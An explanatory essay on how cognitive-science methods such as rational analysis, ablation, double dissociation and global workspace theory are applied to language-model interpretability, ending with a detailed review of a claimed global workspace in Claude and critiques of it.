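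*How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, a post on the blog Infinite Faculty, describes how Stephanie Chan, who trained as a computational neuroscientist, used two known properties of language to explain why models learn from context. One is Zipf's law, that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rᵅ, where r is its rank and α is about 1. The tenth most common word therefore occurs about a tenth as often as the most common, and there is a long tail of rare words. The other is burstiness, which means that a word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely to appear there again. A model can't easily memorise everything in the tail, but when a rare word comes up repeatedly, its earlier uses help to predict the later ones. It therefore predicts better if it memorises common words and learns rare ones from context.

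Chan tested this by training models from scratch on artificial datasets in which she controlled both properties. The two properties were enough to make the models learn new categories in context. The models best balanced memorising common items with learning new ones at an α of about 1, the value found in almost all natural languages.

Without an experiment like this, rational analysis risks becoming an after-the-fact story, since researchers can usually find some problem for which a given behaviour is optimal. Chan's experiment shows that the two properties are sufficient in small, controlled settings. It does not show how much they contribute in a large model trained on real text, or which units do the learning.

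The method arguably suits networks better than people, because a network's training objective is known. But developers also train chat models to give acceptable answers, so next-token prediction is only part of what such a model has adapted to. Outside researchers also can't examine the training data for many leading systems.

### The algorithmic level: similarity judgements

Psychologists infer how people represent things such as musical notes by asking them to rate how similar each pair is. They then use multidimensional scaling to place the notes as points in space, with similar notes close together. People judge notes as less similar the further apart they are in pitch, except that similarity rises again when the notes are an octave apart. The points therefore form a helix in which each turn is one octave.

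Ku and colleagues report that GPT-3's ratings produced a similar helix and that GPT-4's ratings of colours reproduced the human pattern, although both models were trained largely on text. The method needs only a model's answers, so it works on systems whose activations are secret.

For the same reason, the method cannot establish how the activations are arranged. People rate the notes by hearing them, but a language model may have read that notes an octave apart sound alike, and a stored sentence saying so could produce the same ratings as a helix in the activations. A researcher with access to the network could look for the helix in the activations and intervene on it. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's similarity judgements violate the rules that distances must obey, in which case a spatial map is misleading even for people.

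A model's answers can also depend on how the researcher asks. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 replied cautiously and advised against stereotypes. Ku and colleagues describe a study by Bai and colleagues in which models had to choose between "Julia" and "Ben" for words such as "home", "office", "salary" and "wedding". GPT-4 often linked Julia with home and weddings and Ben with office and salary. The study adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists developed partly because people hide attitudes they expect others to disapprove of. The human test measures reaction times, while the adapted version records the model's choices, so evidence that the human test works doesn't automatically support the adapted version.

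### The implementation level: searching for a language network

At the implementation level, Ku and colleagues distinguish methods that find which activity accompanies a function from methods that test whether that activity causes the behaviour. Functional localizers are of the first kind. Neuroscientists use them to identify brain regions by what the regions respond to instead of by their anatomical position. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of method by combining a localizer with ablation.

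1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words. These came from experiments on people, in which the lists control for everything that reading involves apart from language.
2. They recorded the activation of every unit at the output of every layer. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total.
3. They ranked the units by how reliably they were more active on sentences, using the statistic t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240), where m₁ and m₂ are a unit's average activations on sentences and on non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A unit that averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.4 on non-words, with both standard deviations equal to 1, has a t of about 8.8.
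4. They ablated the units at the top of the ranking by setting them to zero and tested the model's language again. The top 1% of Llama-3-8B is about 1,311 units.
5. They ablated an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest, and repeated this with three different draws.

They studied 18 models in all and ran the language ablations on ten, from GPT-2 Large to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader language understanding. The average scores for the ten models were:

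| Test | No ablation | Top 1% of language units ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

BLiMP consists of minimal pairs, so guessing would score 50. The effect was more concentrated in some models than in others. Ablating only the top 0.125% reduced Gemma-2B's average over the three tests from 69.7 to 45.4, but reduced Llama-3.1-8B's only from 77.1 to 75.4.

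The selected units also responded much as the human language network does. They were more active on new sentences than on scrambled words or sentences with made-up content words, and least active on scrambled non-words. They responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues predicted brain recordings better with small sets of language units than with small sets of random units, but this advantage disappeared for larger sets.

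The selected units clearly matter, but their role may not be specific to language. After they were ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". A model in that state will fail any test. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that cannot process sentences cannot do any task posed in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe.

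In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object to the ablation itself. Activations are rarely zero, so setting many of them to zero can disrupt later layers regardless of what the units do. Some units also have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding their values can severely impair a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer selected these outliers.

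The ranking makes this somewhat less likely than they suggest, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change its t-statistic. But an outlier that responds reliably to sentences would still rank high. The random control could not reveal this problem, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units only from outside the selected set. A better control would ablate unselected units with equally large activations.

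The localizer may also miss units that matter, because it ranks units by how strongly they respond. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* notes that networks often represent simple or common features more strongly than complex or rare ones, even when both are equally important to the computation.

Localizers for other abilities gave weaker results. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy ones (numbers up to 20). For theory of mind, or reasoning about what other people believe, they contrasted ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about a misleading photograph or sign. They found specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four.

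Even the three are not clear cases. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected the ablation to hurt performance more on harder mathematics questions, and they list Phi-3.5-Mini as fitting this pattern. But its score fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by only 5 on the hardest. Its score on the hardest questions had little room to fall, since it started at 32% and guessing among four answers gives 25%. Falcon-7B began at about 25% overall, so no ablation could have shown much. In Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 58.5%, ablating the selected units did slightly less harm than ablating random ones.

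The linking hypothesis may be the problem here. People work harder on hard sums, and the corresponding brain network becomes more active. A language model of this kind does the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the sum, so we have no particular reason to expect it to have "effort" units that respond to difficulty.

### Double dissociation

When damage impairs one ability and spares another, the two may depend on different parts of the system, or the impaired ability may be more easily disrupted. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs the first ability but not the second, and damage to another part does the reverse.

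These invented scores show the pattern for two sets of units in a language model:

| Units ablated | Grammar test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 |
| Set A | 55 | 78 |
| Set B | 88 | 40 |
| Random set | 89 | 79 |

Removing set B harms arithmetic rather than grammar, which rules out the explanation that grammar is easily disrupted and arithmetic is robust. The random set shows that losing this many units does little harm in general.

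The table would not rule out that sets A and B do other things, or that grammar and arithmetic share some units. It also covers only one kind of reasoning, arithmetic, and one grammar test, and a different grammar test might depend on other units.

A neurologist can only study the injuries that patients happen to have, but a researcher with a network can try thousands of sets of units and report the pair with the clearest results. She should therefore choose the sets using one group of test items and measure the damage on another. The study by AlKhamissi and colleagues could not have shown a double dissociation between language and reasoning, because ablating the language units left the models unable to read the questions.

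### Are grammar and reasoning separate in a language model?

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) distinguished between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word choice. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. According to the paper, a dedicated network in the human brain handles formal competence. The researchers argued that language models of the time were much better at formal than functional competence, and suggested that separating the two in models, as they are separated in the brain, might help.

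Hanna and colleagues tested whether training alone produces such a separation. They chose five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

For each task, they searched for a circuit, which is a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to do the task. To test a candidate circuit for agreement, they run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit is complete, the model should still prefer "are". They measure this by faithfulness:

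F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the intact model's performance, in this case the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. m₀ is the same quantity when all activations come from the other sentence, and m_C is the same quantity when only the circuit keeps its own activations. If m is 0.7, m₀ is −0.5 and m_C is 0.52, then F is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit whose F reached 0.85. The circuit for agreement contained 0.7% of the model's connections on average.

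They then compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either. Cross-task faithfulness is the F that one task's circuit achieves on another task. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

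Hanna and colleagues found no language network when they measured the overlap between circuits. Circuits for two grammar (formal) tasks have little more in common than a circuit for grammar and one for reasoning (a functional task). To check whether the functional circuits merely included components for reading the question, they added two tasks without ordinary language: arithmetic written in symbols and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09, about as much as the functional circuits did.

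Measuring cross-task faithfulness leads to a different conclusion. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or from individual neurons. The formal circuits are still far from interchangeable, since a median faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical one recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another formal task.

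Hanna and colleagues put considerable trust in cross-task faithfulness because overlap counts vital and trivial connections equally. This seems reasonable, but overlap is closer to what neuroscientists do when they check whether two tasks activate the same region. The method that better matches brain research is therefore probably the less informative one here. The human benchmark is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues cite neuroscientists who think the case for the language network relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who reject the division between formal and functional language altogether.

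"Grammar" may be too broad a category. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) found that several kinds of agreement depend on shared units, in Russian and Chinese as well as English. Among 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

### A double dissociation in larger models

The strongest evidence for separation so far comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different brain network.

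They wrote minimal pairs for every task, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", instead of contrasting sentences with non-words. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron, so even a very active neuron scores zero if it doesn't affect the answer. For each task, they then set the top 0.1% of neurons to their activations on the alternative problem and measured performance on all the other tasks.

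| Neurons ablated | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When Han and colleagues ablated the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason, and when they ablated the physical-reasoning neurons, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not obtain this pattern. Replacing the activations with zeros or averages gave similar results, so the gentler intervention cannot fully explain why the two studies differ. Han and colleagues also chose their neurons differently and took them from inside the layers, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues used the layers' outputs.

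Their main figures are a fall of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. The first is an average over pairs of tasks, and about two-thirds of those pairs come from formal reasoning because it accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the figure to 19.1%. The dissociation remains, but it is much weaker for social reasoning than it is on average.

Even within a domain, most of the top neurons for one task are not among the top neurons for another. The average overlap was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. If each task has 100 top neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 23 of them, and two from different domains share about 6.

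Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce some of the overlap. Han and colleagues found that the similarity of the prompts did not fully explain it. They also tested GPT-2, which represents word meanings but could not do the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. That makes vocabulary a less likely explanation, though a model that fails a task may have no mechanism for that task. A more direct test would put the vocabulary of one domain into the problems of another, for example by asking how many of eight angry guests are still angry after three calm down. If the theory is right, answering this should depend on the neurons for arithmetic.

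The comparison with the brain is less certain than the dissociation. Han and colleagues note that many of their 46 tasks have never been run in a brain scanner, so they assigned those tasks to networks on general grounds. They suggest their method could predict which brain network a new task will engage, and experiments on people could then check the assignments.

### Sentences that invite a wrong reading

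Psycholinguists use garden-path sentences to study how people interpret a sentence as they read it. For example, "When the boy called the girl left" at first suggests that the boy called the girl. At "left", the reader has to reinterpret the sentence, because the girl is the one who left. Such sentences can show which cues readers rely on and whether they consider one analysis at a time or several.

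Garden-path sentences suit language models because next-word probabilities show which reading the model favours before the rest of the sentence resolves the ambiguity. After "When the boy called the girl", a comma fits the reading in which he called her, and a verb fits the reading in which the girl is the subject of the next clause. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find the features that determine which continuation the model makes more probable.

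Many of the important features concerned sentence structure, but some reflected shortcuts unrelated to syntax. A researcher who saw only that a model chose the correct continuation could easily have credited the choice entirely to grammar. Most of the active features supported one reading and some supported the other, which suggests that the models gave weight to both readings at once.

Experiments on attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, suggest a similar mixture of cues. In *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, a symposium summary by Leshinskaya and Webb (2025), the psychologist Idan Blank describes testing heads that specialise in a single grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. He chose these heads because they seemed the most likely to ignore meaning, but even they responded to whether a sentence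 was plausible. People's grammatical processing is also sensitive to plausibility, so the models resemble people in this respect, but "verb-object head" is an incomplete label. Blank also found that some heads track who did what to whom, but that the models, unlike people, don't combine this information into their representation of the whole sentence.

In experiments on people, a researcher can follow a garden-path sentence with a question such as "Did the boy call the girl?" and treat the answer as evidence of how the person understood the sentence. Hanna and Mueller found that when the models answered follow-up questions about a sentence, they did not reuse the features that had processed it. These models' answers are therefore poor evidence of how they processed the sentence.

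## Neuroscientists and the claim of a global workspace in Claude

A language model that cannot report how it processed a sentence may still be able to report other things it computes. People can also report only a small part of what their brains do. Someone can say what she plans to cook, for example, but not how her brain recognises a face. Global workspace theory is an influential explanation of this difference. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic claim to have found something like a global workspace in Claude, the company's language model. Two of the neuroscientists behind the theory questioned the researchers during the work, and some of their questions led to new experiments.

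### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. They share information through a global workspace, a limited store that broadcasts its contents to all of them. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available for speech, reasoning and planning, while other processing stays unconscious.

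Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this idea into a theory about neurons. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three commentaries that Anthropic invited, describes the workspace as a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The network amplifies one piece of information and keeps it active. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of a piece of information is nothing more than that information entering this network, so a machine could in principle be conscious of it too.

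Many philosophers would object that this covers only access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like, may be something else. Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about access and take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

Applying the theory to a language model requires a linking hypothesis, because the brain's workspace depends on loops between regions, and a transformer (the kind of network Claude is) has no such loops while it computes a single token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the workspace's functions rather than its anatomy. They asked whether the model has representations that it can report, activate when instructed to, use as steps in reasoning and pass to many different operations, while routine processing continues without them.

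### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method for finding concepts that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. Take the activation h at layer ℓ for one token. A small change in h alters the last layer's activations, both at that token and at later ones, and so changes which words the model is likely to produce. The matrix of these effects is a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand passages that resembled the model's training text:

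J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for all tokens t and all t′ ≥ t

The lens averages effects across passages, which gives more weight to directions that make the model more likely to output a word in many contexts. Suppose that moving h by 0.1 in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one passage and by 0.1 in another. The effects are 3 and 1 per unit, so the average is 2. A direction that promotes "spider" in only one unusual passage would have an average near zero.

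The model uses a matrix, W_U, to turn its last activation into a score for every token. Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives one direction for each token, called the token's J-lens vector. To read an activation h, researchers compute W_U · norm(J_ℓ h), where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and look at the tokens with the highest scores.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It is not a subspace like those in distributed alignment search. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so without the limit on how many vectors are used, they could produce almost any activation. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

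Researchers can also use the vectors to intervene. To swap Spanish for French, they write the activation as

h = c₁ v_Spanish + c₂ v_French + r,

where r is perpendicular to both vectors, and exchange c₁ and c₂. If c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 0.5, the new activation is 0.5 v_Spanish + 3 v_French + r. Nobody fits these directions to the answers that the experiment is supposed to produce. That largely protects the method from the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, in which a flexible enough search finds whatever algorithm it looks for.

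The lens can show only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some readouts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their default model, readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The layers they call the workspace run from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network (they number layers from 0 to 100 by depth). In the last few layers, which they call "motor" layers, the lens mostly shows the next word.

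### Evidence from swaps and ablations

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

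Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has the answer. This is evidence that the swap doesn't work merely because the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8". To test whether the J-space had a special role, Gurnee and colleagues also found a vector for each intermediate concept by a different method, using average activations, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, although it made up only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed. These results are strong evidence that this kind of reasoning depends mostly on a small part of the activation.

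The theory also predicts that routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the language's J-lens vector for another's while the model processed the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Normal result | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
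| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |

Results for the other seven passages were similar. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in every task, including those where swapping it had no effect. As with Lasri and colleagues' probes, finding a concept in the network did not show that the network used it.

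In another test, a line's character count entered the J-space only when Sonnet 4.5 was asked about it. The model can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires some record of how many characters each line has. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from F to S.

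They then ablated the J-space more broadly, removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable and picking answers out of a text. It fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and two-step reasoning. Arithmetic word problems suffered much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because its written text then contained the intermediate results.

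This is only a single dissociation, though. Most of the spared tasks involve choosing a label or copying a phrase, whereas many of the impaired ones require free writing. The Spanish swap is better evidence because it affected one-word answers but not free writing.

### The neuroscientists' questions and the experiments that followed

In late May and early June 2026, Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project. Their first draft praised the work and listed what was missing. In the final version they kept that list and set the later findings in italics, so readers can see which criticisms came before which results.

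Their main complaint was that nobody had shown all-or-none entry into the workspace. When people are shown something at the threshold of visibility, after about a quarter of a second the brain's response either surges into widespread, sustained activity, which the theory calls ignition, or dies away. The same stimulus can produce either result on different trials. To test for this in a model, Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing it an image at different contrasts.

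Gurnee and colleagues ran a related test with words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the numbers that represent two countries' names at the input, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, and raised α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved from country B to country A roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near B and then switched abruptly to A as α rose. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the activation was near B in some sentences and near A in others, and rarely in between.

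The model clearly settles on one interpretation, but whether this resembles ignition is less certain. In the brain, ignition is supposed to separate what enters the workspace from what does not. Here, the switch appears in the activation as a whole, most of which lies outside the J-space, and develops somewhat sooner inside it. The experiment also could not show whether a faint stimulus fails to enter the workspace, because every input contained either one country at full strength or a mixture of the two.

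Dehaene and Naccache also thought the workspace's capacity was high. Gurnee and colleagues had found about 25 J-lens vectors active at a time, whereas people can hold about three or four items in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that several vectors often described a single thing. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model lists of 80 words and checked, after each word, which list words were among the lens's top 25 tokens. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were in the top 25, however long the list became. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was there after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. If the list changed from animals to colours, the animals dropped out of the top 25 within a few words.

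Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space holds many tokens but only about six coherent ideas. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the 25 tokens were counted at one layer and the six ideas across all the workspace layers. At a single layer, only one or two unrelated words were present. The limit also differs from a limit on human memory, because attention lets the model go back to any earlier word.

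People who are concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit, or notice a second stimulus hundreds of milliseconds late. Dehaene and Naccache therefore asked about interference between two tasks. Claude could think about two concepts at once when told to, even at the same token. It did worse at multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind, although Dehaene and Naccache call the loss moderate and are unsure whether the limit resembles the human one. (They do not name the version of Claude for this test or for the tests of delay and avoidance.)

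The question about delays came from conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. Learning can happen without awareness if the two overlap in time, but according to Dehaene and Naccache, it requires conscious access if there is a gap of a second or two between them. Lindsey suggested an equivalent for Claude, using sequences whose first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired Claude's ability to complete the sequences across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

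The human explanation may not apply to a transformer, which doesn't have to keep "violin" active during the gap because attention can retrieve it later. Longer gaps may also just be harder, so this result needs a control that ablates the same number of random directions. If difficulty is the cause, that ablation should also hurt performance at longer gaps.

The last test compared deliberate control with an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, but didn't name the country. They then asked Claude to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the vector for "France" in late workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Ablating it in early workspace layers barely affected naming, but made Claude fail to avoid "France" about five times as often.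 Dehaene and Naccache compare this result to the role of the prefrontal cortex in suppressing strong habitual responses in people and other primates.

This seems the most informative of the five experiments because the two ablations together come close to a double dissociation. However, the commentary gives only the ratio between the failure rates, and a rise from 1% to 5% would be much less impressive than one from 15% to 75%.

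The commentary gives no result for several other proposals:

- The image at graded contrast, shown to a model that accepts pictures.
- The local-global test, which neuroscientists use with patients. After many repetitions of AAAAB, the final B is still surprising given the As just before it, but expected given the whole pattern. The brain detects the local surprise even in sleep or coma, while learning the whole pattern depends on consciousness.
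- Whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. The nearest finding is that "damn" and words for failure appeared after the model failed to suppress a thought.
- Whether a suitably divided model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long study whether AI systems could be conscious, three of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research and Shiller at Rethink Priorities. In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues divide "Claude has a global workspace" into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

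1. **Privileged set.** The model can report certain representations and use them flexibly.
2. **Privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified whole. Shared mechanisms control what enters and how the contents affect the rest of the network.
3. **Full workspace.** The stream also has the structure that the theory describes. It connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

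The neuroscientists consider the evidence for a privileged set of representations strong. They see encouraging signs of a stream but are not convinced. The alternative is that some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through largely unrelated mechanisms. Wide influence doesn't rule this out, because the J-lens selects vectors by their influence on output.

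The capacity limit would suggest a single stream, but the lens may miss concepts that have no single-token name, so the true capacity could be higher. There is also some evidence of a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content from one token to another. In one experiment, they planted a concept in the activations and asked the model what it had detected. The model named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they ablated these heads. Ablating random heads did not cause a comparable drop. Butlin and colleagues note that the scores used to select the heads are averages, so each head may carry only part of the J-space, or carry it imperfectly. No one yet knows what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

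Nobody has shown that Claude has a full global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of self-contained modules, and without modules it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. The separate sets of neurons that Han and colleagues found for language and three kinds of reasoning might be such modules. A useful next experiment would test whether those sets exchange information through J-lens vectors. Butlin and colleagues nevertheless accept "global workspace" as a description, which seems generous because the evidence fully supports only the weakest of their three claims.

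They call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, but remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. In a further experiment that supports this caution, ablating part of the J-space made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe their own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Their descriptions of another person's experiences also became flatter, so the ablation seems to affect how the models write about experience in general.

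### A partial replication on another model

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia from an advance draft of the paper, and averaged the Jacobian over 25 passages where Anthropic had used a thousand. Nanda reports these results:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
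|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model was about to name | Weak effect in the right direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into bands | Similar but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the workspace |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Intermediate concepts in prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
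| Concepts that a passage only suggests | Low scores, but he counts it as a success |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda says that he replicated the core claims. His result for two-step questions is a bigger problem than that summary suggests, because such questions provided the main evidence that Claude reasons through the J-space. In Qwen, the "France" direction may change the answer to "Paris" only because it is related to the "Paris" direction. He thinks his questions may have been too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from a weaker model or from his own mistakes.

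The lens's findings also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", and the lens showed these when the model read crossword clues, puns and other ambiguous text. Steering the activations away from these tokens made the model miss wordplay more often. Nanda regards this as preliminary, and suspects that English-language models have something similar that a lens limited to single tokens can't detect.

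He is convinced that Claude has a working memory for intermediate results, but he would have expected one even without a theory of consciousness. A model that takes several steps before it answers has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many parts of the network use a concept, it is efficient to store it in a consistent form. He declines to give a strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace, saying that he doesn't feel qualified and finds it the least interesting claim. He grants that the theory seemed to make useful predictions, but warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of results like this".

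His argument requires stronger evidence from the neuroscientists. Any efficient network might do multi-step reasoning through shared representations, so that finding gives workspace theory little extra support. Abrupt entry, interference between tasks and the loss of deliberate avoidance would support the theory more, because no one would expect them from a plain working memory. The tests for these effects came out of the exchange with Dehaene and Naccache, and some of the results are currently among the least settled.

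### Hoel's objection that the claim is unfalsifiable

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, a post on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, that the whole approach is circular. Roughly, he says that researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with some independent sign of what a subject is conscious of, usually the subject's reports. If the theory defines consciousness as whatever the subject can report, the predictions and the reports come from the same source and can never disagree, which Hoel calls strict dependency. The J-lens measures how far an activation disposes the model to say something, so he thinks it builds reportability into everything that follows.

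This is a strong objection to conclusions about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that consciousness is just global availability, and no experiment on the J-space could show one occurring without the other. The swaps and ablations provide no independent sign of experience in Claude.

Hoel goes further, however, and suggests that the other properties follow naturally from reportability, asking how it could fail to involve internal reasoning or generalisation. But a network could easily use one representation for answering questions and another for the underlying computation, and Hanna and Mueller found roughly this in the models they tested. The vector for "spider" could have affected only whether Claude said "spider". Some predictions did fail. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another across 16 different operations, such as giving a country's capital or its language,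 the answer changed as intended in only 76 of 192 trials, and swaps of number words worked poorly. The avoidance experiment is especially hard to explain by reportability alone, because removing "France" from the early layers left the model able to say the word but made it worse at avoiding it.

Hoel also points out that a simpler method, the logit lens, finds much of the same structure. The logit lens skips the Jacobian and applies W_U directly to a middle layer, as if the model had to answer at once. He takes the overlap as a sign that the J-space is little more than a measure of output. Results from a third method, the tuned lens, suggest otherwise. Researchers train it to predict the model's next word from each layer, and it does this best of the three, but it tends to skip the intermediate concepts and show the answer. If closeness to the output were all that mattered, the tuned lens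 should have been the best at finding the workspace.

He has a stronger case about the boundaries. The lens reads the last few layers very well, but Gurnee and colleagues exclude them from the workspace because they mostly represent the next word. They admit that this decision was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference. The lower boundary has better support because the abrupt switch between two countries, which they could measure without the lens, begins at about the same layer.

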